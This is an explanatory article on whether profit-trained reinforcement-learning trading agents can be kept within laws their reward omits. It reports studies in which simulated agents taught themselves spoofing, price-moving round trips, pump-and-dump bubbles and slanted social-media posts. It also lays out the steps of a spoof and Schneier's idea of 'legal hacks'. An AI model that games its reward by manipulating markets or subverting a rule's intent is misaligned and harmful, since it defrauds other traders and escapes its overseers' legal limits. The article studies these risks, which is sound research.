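# Can an agent trained only to maximise a reward be kept within laws the reward does not mention?

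## What does it mean to train an agent on a reward that leaves out the law?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that bring in the highest total reward. RL produced programs that play Go better than any human, and researchers in universities and in finance now apply it to trading, where it can find strategies that nobody wrote down in advance.

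Profit is the natural choice of reward for a trading agent, because the firm wants profit and a computer can calculate it to the cent. The firm must also obey the law, but on the day of a trade the profit figure usually doesn't reflect whether the trade was legal, so the agent gets the same reward for a dollar made either way. The most direct work on whether such an agent can still stay within the law concerns one offence, spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders in a market with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades against them, usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

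### A small trading agent

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a small agent to trade a single stock in a simulated market.

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which here consists of seven yes-or-no facts: whether the agent holds the stock, whether it bought at a good price, whether the stock is cheap now, whether selling now would meet its profit target, whether selling now would exceed its permitted loss, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether the market has moved since it placed them.

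The agent then picks one of six actions. It can buy immediately at whatever price is available, offer to buy at slightly below the current price, cancel and reissue such an offer, sell everything it holds, cancel all its unfilled orders, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss in dollars whenever it sells its shares, minus a small charge for every request it sends to the exchange. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training means improving that policy.

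Improving it by what measure? A good trade often begins with a cost, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. RL uses the return instead, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the action after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step after the first. Suppose the agent pays a $1 charge to buy, waits one step, then sells for a $50 gain, less another $1 charge. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 49, or $38.69. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, describes the usual aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return among all possible policies. The return is an expected one because the same action can lead to different results on different days.

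Byrd's agent gets there by Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of a state s and an action a. Seven yes-or-no facts allow at most 128 states, so with six actions the table has at most 768 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

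new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between what just happened and what the table predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to correct. In the trade above, suppose α is 1 and every entry starts at zero. After the first run, only selling has a positive entry, 49. On the second run, the entry for waiting becomes 0.9 × 49 = 44.10, because waiting led to a state in which selling is worth 49. On the third run, the entry for buying becomes −1 + 0.9 × 44.10 = 38.69, which is the full return.

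Credit moves backwards in this way from a profitable sale to whatever preceded it. An action that earns nothing, or even costs money, can end up with a high value because of what tends to follow. (The agent also has to try actions that look poor now and then, or it would never find out. Byrd's does so by choosing at random, with the odds tilted towards the higher entries.)

### The order book, and how to spoof it

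An exchange keeps a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, called the order book. An offer to buy is a bid and an offer to sell is an ask. A trader who will pay at most $99.99 sends a limit order at that price. If nobody will sell at that price, the order waits in the book until somebody does or the trader cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best offer on the other side.

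Most cancellations are innocent. The price moves and an old bid no longer makes sense, or a company asks for more than it needs, gets enough, and withdraws the rest.

Traders can see the book, so it also serves as a source of information. A pile of bids just under the current price suggests that many people want to buy, and some fast traders respond by trying to buy first. A spoofer lives off that response. Take a stock with a best bid of $99.99 and a best ask of $100.01. The prices are invented, but the sequence is the standard one:

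1. Buy 1,000 shares at $100.01.
2. Place several large bids at about $99.97, slightly under the best bid, so that anyone who wants to sell will trade with other people first.
3. Wait while other traders react to the apparent demand and raise their own bids, say to $100.10. Move the false bids up behind them, always close to the best bid and never at the front.
4. Sell the 1,000 shares at $100.10.
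5. Cancel the false bids.

The spoofer makes $90 before fees. An immediate resale at $99.99, with no false bids in the book, would have lost $20. The difference comes from the traders who paid more for the stock because of demand that did not exist. The spoofer does take some risk, because a big seller could fill the false bids before they are cancelled.

Now compare the five steps with the six actions of Byrd's agent. Buying at once, bidding below the price, refreshing the bid, selling and cancelling are all on the list, and each has an honest use. There is no action called "spoof" that a designer could delete. As Byrd puts it, "All available actions are individually normative", meaning acceptable by human standards. What makes a spoof is the order in which they come. Byrd illustrates this with two sequences:

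| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | buy | bid | bid | bid | sell | cancel | cancel | cancel |
| Not spoofing | bid | cancel | sell | bid | bid | buy | cancel | cancel |

Both rows contain one purchase, one sale, three bids and three cancellations. In the top row, the trader has all three bids in the order book during the sale, when a higher price helps the trader. In the bottom row, the trader has no bids in the book when selling and two when buying, when they could only raise the purchase price.

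### Why this law is awkward for this kind of agent

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section defines spoofing as placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone trades against it. The ban dates from 2010 and covers futures and related markets, but Byrd applies the definition to a simulated stock. Byrd reports that in 2020 the regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

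Byrd argues that financial regulation causes trouble for an RL agent because many rules refer to intent and need interpretation, and the penalties arrive years later.

Intent appears nowhere in the machinery described above. The state records that the agent has open orders. It does not record what the orders are for, and neither does the reward. A trader who bids in earnest and then has a change of mind sends the exchange the same two messages as a trader who never meant to buy. (How a court could find intent in a program at all is a separate legal problem.)

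Interpretation means deciding which of those two traders one is looking at. In its guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), says that a good-faith cancellation is not spoofing, and that it distinguishes the two by looking at the market context, the person's pattern of trading and other relevant circumstances. A partial fill doesn't settle the question, because both honest orders and spoofs can be partly filled. An industry group had complained that, without a test of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices were "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited conduct. The CFTC declined to add that test and kept to the intent to cancel. By contrast, a few lines of code could check compliance with a neighbouring rule in the same statute, against buying at a price above the lowest available offer, which the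 agency had proposed to enforce whatever the trader's intent.

Byrd's learning agents train for ten simulated market days. A real investigation would hardly have opened by then, let alone ended in a sanction (a fine, a ban or another penalty from a court or regulator). So the most obvious signal that something was wrong would come after training had ended.

Spoofing is also harder to prevent because each separate order is lawful. Most research on safe RL has dealt with limits on the current state, such as a speed limit for a car. Ashton points out that many laws instead restrict whole sequences of states and actions, so an agent needs some record of what it has already done to tell whether its next step is legal. The agent's state contains only seven yes-or-no facts about the present, so when it is one cancellation away from completing a spoof, its state may look the same as that of an honest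 trader with a stale bid.

### Two ways to take the question

Whether an agent that trains only for profit can stay within the law depends on how strictly one takes the word "only".

Taken strictly, this means that profit is the only training signal and nothing else limits what the agent does. Training ranks policies by their expected return, so a spoofing policy ties with an honest one if they earn the same and ranks higher if it earns more. The agent may still obey the law, because honest trading happens to pay best in its market or because it never finds the profitable offence, but nothing in the training favours that result. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) make the same point in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, where they write that RL agents optimise rewards without "regulatory awareness". They connect this to reward misspecification, a wider problem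 in machine learning in which the objective fails to capture everything the designer wanted. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents find the illegal strategy, and in Byrd's work they did find it.

A fine is a loss, so profit, properly counted, arguably already includes the law. But a market simulator contains no fines unless a programmer adds them, and doing so adds a signal about the law. Strictly speaking, the agent is then no longer trained only on a reward that leaves out the law.

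Taken loosely, the question allows such additions and becomes a practical one about which of them work, how reliably, and how much profit they cost. Researchers already treat the possible controls as separate components. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of how several controls interact when applied together to trading agents, lists among its predecessors Byrd's method of discouraging spoofing during training, a "runtime shield" that operates while the agent trades, and a simulator that separates a trader's reasoning, its orders, enforcement and monitoring. In all, a legal limit can enter in five places.

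- The reward. The designer can subtract a penalty for suspicious conduct or scale down the profit from it, which is a form of reward shaping. Byrd multiplies the profit from a sale by one minus the score of a detector, a model that learns from labelled examples to rate how much a run of orders looks like spoofing. At a score of 0.9, a tenth of the profit remains.
- A constraint. The designer keeps a separate tally of violations and looks for the most profitable policy whose expected tally stays under a fixed limit. Ashton notes a drawback: the agent can still commit violations while it is exploring, which makes learning outside a simulator risky.
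- The available actions. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, describes an RL trader that could discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders". Take away cancellation and the five steps above cannot be completed, though honest traders need to cancel too. A shield is more selective. It checks each action as the agent proposes it and blocks only those it classes as unlawful.
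- Prior knowledge. The agent need not start from a blank table. It can begin by imitating a law-abiding expert, or it can be a language model whose training text included statutes and court cases. Ashton has doubts about imitation, because many different objectives could explain the same good behaviour and the agent may pick up the wrong one.
- Enforcement after the fact. An exchange or a regulator reviews the trading record and imposes a sanction. The sanction falls on the firm, and it changes the agent's conduct only if somebody at the firm then retrains the agent, restricts it or switches it off.

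## Do agents trained only for profit end up breaking market rules?

Byrd's agent learned to spoof when none of those limits were in place. Agents in several other simulated markets have learned other ways to move prices for their own gain. All of this evidence comes from markets that researchers built, so how they built them matters as much as the results.

### Spoofing in Byrd's market

Byrd put 1,010 other trading programs in the market. Five hundred "zero-intelligence" traders place random bids and offers around a private estimate of what the stock is worth. Another 500, the value traders, buy when the market price is below their estimate and sell when it is above. The remaining ten read the order book and trade at high speed to get ahead of the next small price movement. False bids can directly mislead only these ten. Byrd's agent is also faster than they are, because its messages reach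 the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while theirs take at least 21 millionths.

Before training an agent, Byrd checked that spoofing would be profitable. A hand-written spoofing program made money across a wide range of order sizes. Byrd then wrote two fixed trading rules, one honest and one that spoofed, using the same kinds of information and actions that the learning agent would have. The honest rule earned an average of $517 a day and the spoofing rule $48,627.

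The first learning agent could not spoof because it had only three of the six actions (buy at once, sell everything, do nothing), so it could neither leave a bid waiting in the book nor cancel one. After training, it earned an average of $405 a day in testing and lost money on only 5% of days. Byrd then gave the agent all six actions and kept the market and training method the same. With bids of 2,500 shares, this unconstrained agent earned $61,764 a day. With other bid sizes, it earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day. Averaged over all bid sizes, its orders scored 0.755 on Byrd's spoofing detector, compared with 0.842 for the hand-written spoofing rule and zero for the honest rule.

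The detector learned from Byrd's own spoofing program, so a high score means that the agent's orders resemble that program's. Byrd acknowledges this and equates spoofing with a high score. The agent's profits and losses also suggest that it was spoofing. It earned about as much as the known spoofers, at the expense of the same traders. It also had occasional days of disastrous losses, which Byrd thinks happened when someone filled its false bids.

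The jump from $405 to $61,764 overstates the profit from spoofing alone, because the second agent gained three actions that also have honest uses. A version that Byrd trained to avoid spoof-like sequences still made about $20,000 a day.

So who lost the money? These are the average daily results per trader, with the unconstrained agent bidding for 2,500 shares:

| | With the restricted agent | With the unconstrained agent |
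|---|---|---|
| Byrd's agent | +$405 | +$61,764 |
| Order-book trader nearest the exchange | +$2,123 | −$214,718 |
| Each of the other nine order-book traders | −$1,776 | −$756,587 |
| Each of the 500 value traders | −$32 | +$3,413 |
| Each of the 500 zero-intelligence traders | +$59 | +$10,510 |

In the right-hand column, the ten order-book traders together lose about $7.0 million a day. The spoofer gets less than 1% of that. About $5.3 million goes to the zero-intelligence traders and $1.7 million to the value traders, who did nothing wrong and gained only because they were on the other side of the trades.

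Byrd suggests that these ordinary traders gain because the order-book traders can no longer exploit them. That can explain only a small part of the gain, since nine of the ten order-book traders were already losing money when nobody spoofed. A more likely explanation is that the false bids lead the fast traders to overpay, mostly for shares sold by the thousand ordinary traders. The harm to the victims was more than a hundred times the agent's profit, and the agent's reward does not reflect that harm.

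### A round trip that moves the price

A trader can also manipulate a price without placing false orders. In July 2026, Tsaknaki and colleagues studied an agent that can only buy and sell and must finish with no stock. Their model has no other traders. A formula determines how the price reacts to each trade, so any profit the agent makes on average must come from its own effect on the price.

When the agent buys v shares in one step, two things happen:

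new market price = old market price + θ × v^δ + random noise

price the agent pays = old market price + κ × v

The term θ × v^δ is the permanent impact, which is how much the purchase shifts the price for everyone afterwards. The term κ × v is a temporary cost, the extra the agent pays for buying many shares at once. Sales push both prices down in the same way. The important part is the exponent δ, which Tsaknaki and colleagues set at 0.1. This makes the permanent impact strongly concave, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far.

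Take an agent that buys v shares at each of 20 steps and sells all of them at step 21. The first purchase raises the value of one lot of shares, the second raises the value of two lots, and so on up to 20, and 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. As for the costs, each purchase costs an extra κv², and the single large sale costs κ(20v)², or 400κv². Altogether:

expected profit = 210 × θ × v^(1+δ) − 420 × κ × v²

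Halving the size of every trade cuts the cost to a quarter but the gain only to 47%, because the gain depends on v^1.1. If the trades are small enough, the gain therefore exceeds the cost. With a linear impact (δ = 1), the gain would also fall to a quarter, so smaller trades would not help. With the paper's values for θ and κ (0.0001 and 0.0003), this round trip would lose money at every size under linear impact.

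Buying 0.05 of a share at a time earns only about 0.0005 per round trip, or a twentieth of a cent if prices are in dollars. Economists call this price manipulation because the trader profits only by moving the price, but the model includes no laws, and a court would want to know more before calling it an offence.

The RL agent was not given any of these formulas. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time step and the current price, and it was trained on 500 simulated round trips. At first it bought and sold haphazardly. By the end of training, it bought steadily for 20 steps, then made a final sale because it was required to finish with no stock.

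Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a more conventional trader that knows the right formula but must estimate θ, κ and δ from a sample of past orders. They also calculated a strategy for a trader that knows everything. The table shows the average profit per round trip in 1,000 fresh simulations, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. Volatility is the size of the random noise. In the first two rows, an asterisk marks profits that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

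| | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent, 500 training runs | 11 | 5* | 5* |
| Full knowledge of formula and values | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Values estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Values estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

The conventional trader does badly on small samples because it misestimates δ. At the middle volatility, its average estimate from 500 orders was 0.79 when the true value was 0.1, and a strategy designed for the wrong market loses heavily. The RL agent learns directly from its trading profits without estimating δ. On average it earns much less than the fully informed trader, but its results also vary much less, which is why its small profit passes the test at the middle volatility and the informed trader's larger profit doesn't. When the noise is low and the sample is large, the conventional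 trader outperforms the RL agent.

At the highest volatility, 0.0168, no trader's profit can be distinguished from luck. This is a problem because that is the realistic setting. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and scaled the impact of trades to match a study of real orders. The two other volatilities are about six and eight times lower. Expected profit doesn't depend on volatility, so the opportunity remains at the highest setting, but on the paper's figures even the fully informed trader would need roughly 50,000 round trips to distinguish that profit from chance.

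The reward also has a problem. As printed in the paper, it equals the price times the number of shares bought, minus the temporary cost. This treats money spent on shares as income, which encourages the agent to buy. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought the shares back at the end. Since the agent must close its position at the last step, steady small trades in either direction produce the profitable pattern. It is hard to say how much of that pattern the agent discovered and how much came from the reward and the compulsory last trade.

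### Traders that chase a rising price

Tsaknaki and colleagues used a formula for the market's reaction. In other studies, the reaction comes from simulated traders that buy because the price has been rising. This makes possible an old fraud called pump and dump, in which a trader drives up the price of something they own and then sells it.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) is an early example that used a genetic algorithm rather than RL. A genetic algorithm also improves by trial and error. It scores a large set of candidates, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering them. Each candidate in the study was a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and was scored only on profit. The market contained 900 ordinary traders whose expectations combined the stock's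 fundamental value, its recent trend and chance.

After 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, the most profitable list opened with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. The ordinary traders expected the rise to continue and kept pushing the price up after the heavy buying had stopped. The program then sold its shares at the higher price. Mizuta had not programmed manipulation or any other trading strategy.

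Mizuta also ran the search with prices that did not respond to the program's trades, as in backtesting, the common practice of trying out a strategy on historical prices. The manipulation disappeared, because the program could not learn that moving the price could be profitable when its trades never moved it. The best list instead tended to buy while the price was below the fundamental value.

That comparison is more useful than the headline result, which comes from a single run of the whole experiment. Every candidate faced the same ordinary traders with the same random numbers, so the search could tailor its list to one sequence of events, and Mizuta did not test the list on any other. The market was also easier to manipulate because its traders could give the trend far more weight than fundamental value or chance. Mizuta drew each trader's weight on the trend from a range of 0 to 100,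 and the other two weights from a range of 0 to 1.

More recent work, led by researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, puts several learning agents into such a market. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a study with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which a few well-informed speculators trade alongside trend-followers and a group of arbitrageurs with limited power to correct the price. The speculators can profit by buying together until there is a bubble and then selling to the trend-followers. This plan is difficult to sustain because each speculator does better by breaking it once the bubble is large, and because the others have little means of punishing a speculator who breaks it if no large bubble forms.

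The agents managed it anyway when there was enough trend-following, and without communicating. They learned rules that depend on whether the price has crossed certain thresholds. (Whether competition law could treat this as an agreement is a separate question.)

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that basic Q-learning agents only react to past results, while the agents in this study also have a planning component that anticipates how a trade now will change conditions later. When the stock's true value rose, the planning agents bought until the price had overshot it, then sold as the price came back down. The basic agents did not do this. So a simple agent's failure to manipulate a market is poor evidence that a more capable one would fail too.

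Agents may also be able to move prices through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained an RL agent on replayed Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund. At each step, the agent chose how many shares to trade and a number that set the mood of a post about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A language model then wrote the post, and another program read the posts and traded on their mood. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and nothing told it what the mood number was for.

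When the posts reached the other program, the agent's average profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803 a day, and the other program's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to slant its posts to its own advantage. That may be right, but there were only 20 trials per stock in each condition, and for most of the stocks the daily profits had standard deviations of between $1,300 and $2,700. If the trials were independent, the increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Byrd also measured the increase on the same stretch of data the agent trained on.

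### From simulated markets to real ones

All of these markets allowed some form of profitable manipulation. Byrd confirmed in advance that spoofing was profitable, and Tsaknaki and colleagues proved that a profitable round trip existed before they trained an agent to look for one. They say that RL does not create manipulation in a market where no opportunity for it exists.

Some studies build manipulation even further into their design. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled spoofing and a related tactic called pinging in advance, so the agent learned when to use them. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) set out to generate manipulative strategies, some of them with deep RL, for a trader with a stake in a benchmark, a published reference price. The trader did worse in the market itself but more than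 made up for it through the benchmark. These studies help explain when manipulation is profitable and whom it hurts, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would come up with it unprompted.

The better experiments support the claim that an agent trained only for profit is liable to learn manipulation if the market rewards it, the agent has the necessary actions, and training lets the agent experience the effects of its own trades. The manipulation goes away when the agent lacks those actions, as in Byrd's restricted version, or doesn't experience those effects, as in Mizuta's backtest.

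Real markets seem to meet the first condition at least some of the time. Byrd cites a study of Korea Exchange data that found widespread spoofing aimed at moving prices, and a survey of the economic literature that found spoofing profitable. The chance to profit from spoofing in Byrd's simulator is therefore not just a quirk of the software.

Manipulation may be much harder to learn in real markets. Byrd's order-book traders keep falling for false bids while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, but a real firm would switch off or rewrite such a program. The noise that hid the profit in Tsaknaki and colleagues' realistic setting would also hinder a learning agent. An agent trained only on historical prices doesn't see how the market responds to its orders, so it can't learn to manipulate that response, at least until it starts learning from live trades.

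Goldstein is more confident that the results carry over to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but algorithms "do not know the difference", so Goldstein considers experiments on them quite credible. The same algorithm will run the same way in a simulation and a real market, but what it learns depends on the market around it, and a simulator can model that market incorrectly. Dou's own result appears only when trend-following is strong, and a simulation can't establish how strong it is in a given real market.

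*The Agentic Regulator* goes further and concludes from the literature that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". The experiments it describes in detail took place in simulators, several of them designed to study spoofing, so "often" can't be read as a rate for real trading, which nobody has measured.

This research also contains no documented case of a learning agent teaching itself to manipulate a live market, though Byrd, Mizuta, Goldstein, and Tsaknaki and colleagues all warn that this could happen. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble recognising one. Goldstein notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. Byrd points out that public market data are also anonymous, so an outside researcher can't tell whether a purchase, a bid and a cancellation came from the same trader.

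## Why not write the law into the reward?

If an agent learns to spoof because spoofing increases its reward, a designer could subtract something from the reward whenever the agent breaks the law. This is easy for some laws. A driving program already has its speed and location as numbers, so the designer can take off ten points for every second it spends above 30 miles per hour in a town. The law against spoofing is harder to express using numbers the agent already has, and so are many other laws that govern a regulated business.

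### Six kinds of law

Ashton sorts laws into six kinds and asks what a program would have to represent in order to apply each of them.

| Kind of law | Example | Time | Probability | Causation | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted state | Driving above 30 mph in a town | – | – | – | – |
| Restricted state that the agent caused | Creating a disorderly market | maybe | maybe | yes | – |
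| Action sequence | Careless driving | yes | – | – | – |
| Action sequence leading to a state | Causing death by careless driving | yes | maybe | maybe | – |
| Inchoate offence | Attempted murder | yes | yes | yes | maybe |
| Intent rule | Spoofing | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A program can check a speed limit from the present state alone, but some laws also depend on who caused that state. Britain's financial regulator, for example, prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly market conditions. A market can become disorderly without the agent's involvement, so to apply the rule, a program has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A designer who instead penalises the agent in every disorderly market will punish it for crashes that others caused, and the agent will learn little about its own conduct.

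Careless driving is an offence even if nobody gets hurt. It consists of conduct over a stretch of time, so the program needs a way to represent before and after. Causing death by careless driving adds a result to the conduct. (Ashton lists causation as only a "maybe" for this kind of law, though the example plainly needs it.)

An inchoate offence is a crime that somebody has begun or prepared but not necessarily completed. The harm may never happen, so the program has to estimate what the conduct was likely to lead to. Rules about intent require everything in the table. For spoofing, the program must represent the sequence of events, their likely effects and the purpose of each order, and Ashton knew of no formal language that could express purpose.

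### From statute to training signal

Ashton divides the work into three tasks, each of which depends on the one before. Encoding means putting the law into a form a machine can process. Determining legality means deciding whether a particular course of conduct breaks the encoded law. Constraining learning means making the agent's policy comply with those decisions during and after training.

Determining legality amounts to building a function, which Ashton calls Γ (gamma), that takes a record of states and actions and returns a verdict:

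Γ(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ) = legal or illegal

For a speed limit, Γ needs only the latest state, sₜ, but for careless driving it needs the whole record. For an inchoate offence it also needs the agent's policy, which determines what the agent would do next. For an intent rule it may need the agent's reward or its estimates of future rewards.

Writing the law into the reward squeezes all three tasks into one line:

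new reward = profit − c, if Γ returns "illegal"

Subtracting the penalty is easy, but the designer still has to choose a penalty c that outweighs the profit from the offence, and has to build Γ. The agent will learn whatever Γ contains, including the mistakes. Ashton adds that when many laws are in force, every available action may sometimes break one of them, so the designer also has to decide which law takes priority.

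### A reward without a memory

Byrd's two order sequences, one a spoof and the other innocent, contain the same eight actions in a different order. Suppose a designer attaches a fixed reward or penalty to each type of order. Both sequences then add up to the same total:

r(buy) + 3 × r(bid) + r(sell) + 3 × r(cancel)

No choice of the four numbers can make the spoof score worse than the innocent sequence. (A discount factor breaks the tie, but only by making early orders count for more, which has nothing to do with spoofing.)

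The designer can do better by using the agent's state, which includes whether it has unfilled orders. A penalty for selling while bids are open would apply to the spoof but not to the other sequence. But it would also apply to honest dealers who offer to buy and sell at the same time, and it would miss a spoofer that cancels its bids just before selling, while the other traders' raised bids are still in the book.

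The difficulty goes beyond trading. Most RL uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has the same structure as this parking rule: a van may stop in a street in the morning or in the afternoon, but not both. Suppose a morning stop earns a reward of m, an afternoon stop earns n, and driving past earns nothing. The three lawful plans, which are to stop only in the morning, only in the afternoon or not at all, are then worth m, n and 0. If the reward is to treat them as equally good, m and n must both be 0. But then the unlawful plan of stopping twice is worth m + n, which is also 0, so the reward treats it as equally good too.

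Adding profit to the reward doesn't help. If each stop earns the firm $5, the van will still stop twice when the charge per stop is below $5, and it will avoid the street altogether when the charge is above $5. A heavy charge on afternoon stops alone would keep the van within the law, but it would also rule out afternoon stops that the law allows. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) examines three further classes of task that can cause this kind of problem. One is tasks with several objectives, which arguably include making a profit within the law.

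Giving the agent a memory solves the problem. If its state records whether the van has already stopped today, a large enough penalty will deter a second stop. Ashton describes the same method and warns that it becomes inefficient when there are many such laws. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so ten would increase the number for Byrd's agent from 128 to 131,072. A full record of the last eight actions, the length of Byrd's two sequences, has about 1.7 million possible values.

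Agents that use neural networks instead of tables can handle far more states, because they generalise from one history to similar ones. Giving an agent memory is therefore possible, though it takes a lot of resources. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists. But the designer must first specify which behaviour is acceptable, and for many laws nobody can do that completely.

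### Precise rules and open standards

Anyone with a speedometer can apply a speed limit, but whether driving is careless depends on the road, the weather and the traffic. Driving at 25 miles per hour is within a limit of 30, but it may still be careless outside a school in fog.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why lawmakers use both precise rules and general standards in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A precise rule against killing works because very few circumstances, such as self-defence, change anyone's view of a killing, and they are fairly easy to describe. The exceptions to a precise rule against carelessness could not be listed in the same way. Stopping, looking and listening is usually a sensible precaution that takes little time, but not when the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. So the law sets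 a standard, "due care", and leaves people to work out what it requires, though they may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they got it wrong.

An RL agent needs its reward during training, before any court has considered its conduct. The designer therefore has to replace the legal standard with something measurable, such as the distance to the car in front, and the agent learns to optimise that measure instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that a designer can reasonably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would find it hard to reward making room for other drivers.

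They also draw on the economics of pay. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure. It can be better to weaken the incentive for the measurable part of a job than to let it crowd out the rest. Profit is much easier to measure than legality, so a trading firm might likewise do well to reward profit less strongly.

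Spoofing law has some of the character of a standard, because the CFTC judges from the circumstances whether a cancellation was in good faith.

### Why no text settles every case

Precise rules run into doubtful cases too. Hart's example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this open texture and gives two reasons for it beyond the vagueness of words. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned cars put a quiet park ahead of drivers' convenience, but hadn't decided whether quiet also mattered more than letting children play with toy cars. More detailed drafting reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because definitions and rules of interpretation also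 consist of general words.

Hart imagines a world in which the problem would disappear because there are finitely many features, all known in advance. The world as Byrd's agent sees it comes close. Its table has at most 768 entries and would stay finite even with a record of past actions, so a designer could in principle mark every entry as allowed or forbidden. But real markets keep producing situations that nobody has listed. A designer who fixes the definition in advance decides those cases "in the dark", as Hart puts it.

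Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, went further, insisting that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself (Schauer 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) describes Fuller's test case, a military truck that stands on a pedestal as a war memorial. Someone who knows what the park rule is for can see why the memorial might be exempt, though nothing in the word "vehicle" suggests an exemption.

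If Fuller was right, a reward that contains only the words of a law is unreliable even in apparently easy cases. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisiting Hart v. Fuller*, sees a strong consensus on Hart's side. On Hart's view, such a reward could at least cover the clear cases. But clear cases may be a small part of what a profit-maximising agent does, even if they make up most of what people do. Training for profit steers an agent towards any profitable conduct that escapes the penalty, and much of that conduct may lie where the law's wording is unclear.

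A designer also cannot settle the meaning of a word once and reuse it in every law. In *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses, the appeal judges disagreed with the magistrates and treated a chicken coop on wheels as a "vehicle" under a rule about tyres. The encyclopedia notes that the coop might not count as a vehicle under a tax on vehicles. If so, a program that stored one yes-or-no answer to whether the coop is a vehicle would be wrong under one of the two laws.

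### What people fill in for themselves

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons to contracts, and that better engineering will not solve the problem. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. They explain that people routinely can't write one because they fail to foresee events, drafting is costly and courts can't verify some of the facts. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

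Their main example is a robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room. It trains in an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk round the vase. The worker knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

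A penalty for broken vases would fix little beyond this example. The boxes might contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, in which case nobody cares about a vase. Or those patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose instead to build agents that can predict what a community would condemn and give those actions a negative weight.

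In 2018 this was a research agenda without a working system. Language models have since made the prediction part much more realistic, but prediction is not enough if the agent uses its understanding of a rule to get around it.

### Maximum profit, legally

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, computer security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) imagines giving an AI the world's financial data, laws and regulations, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects the result to be "all sorts of novel hacks", meaning conduct that follows the rules but subverts their intent. Tax advisers already look for such hacks. One, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", uses Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax.

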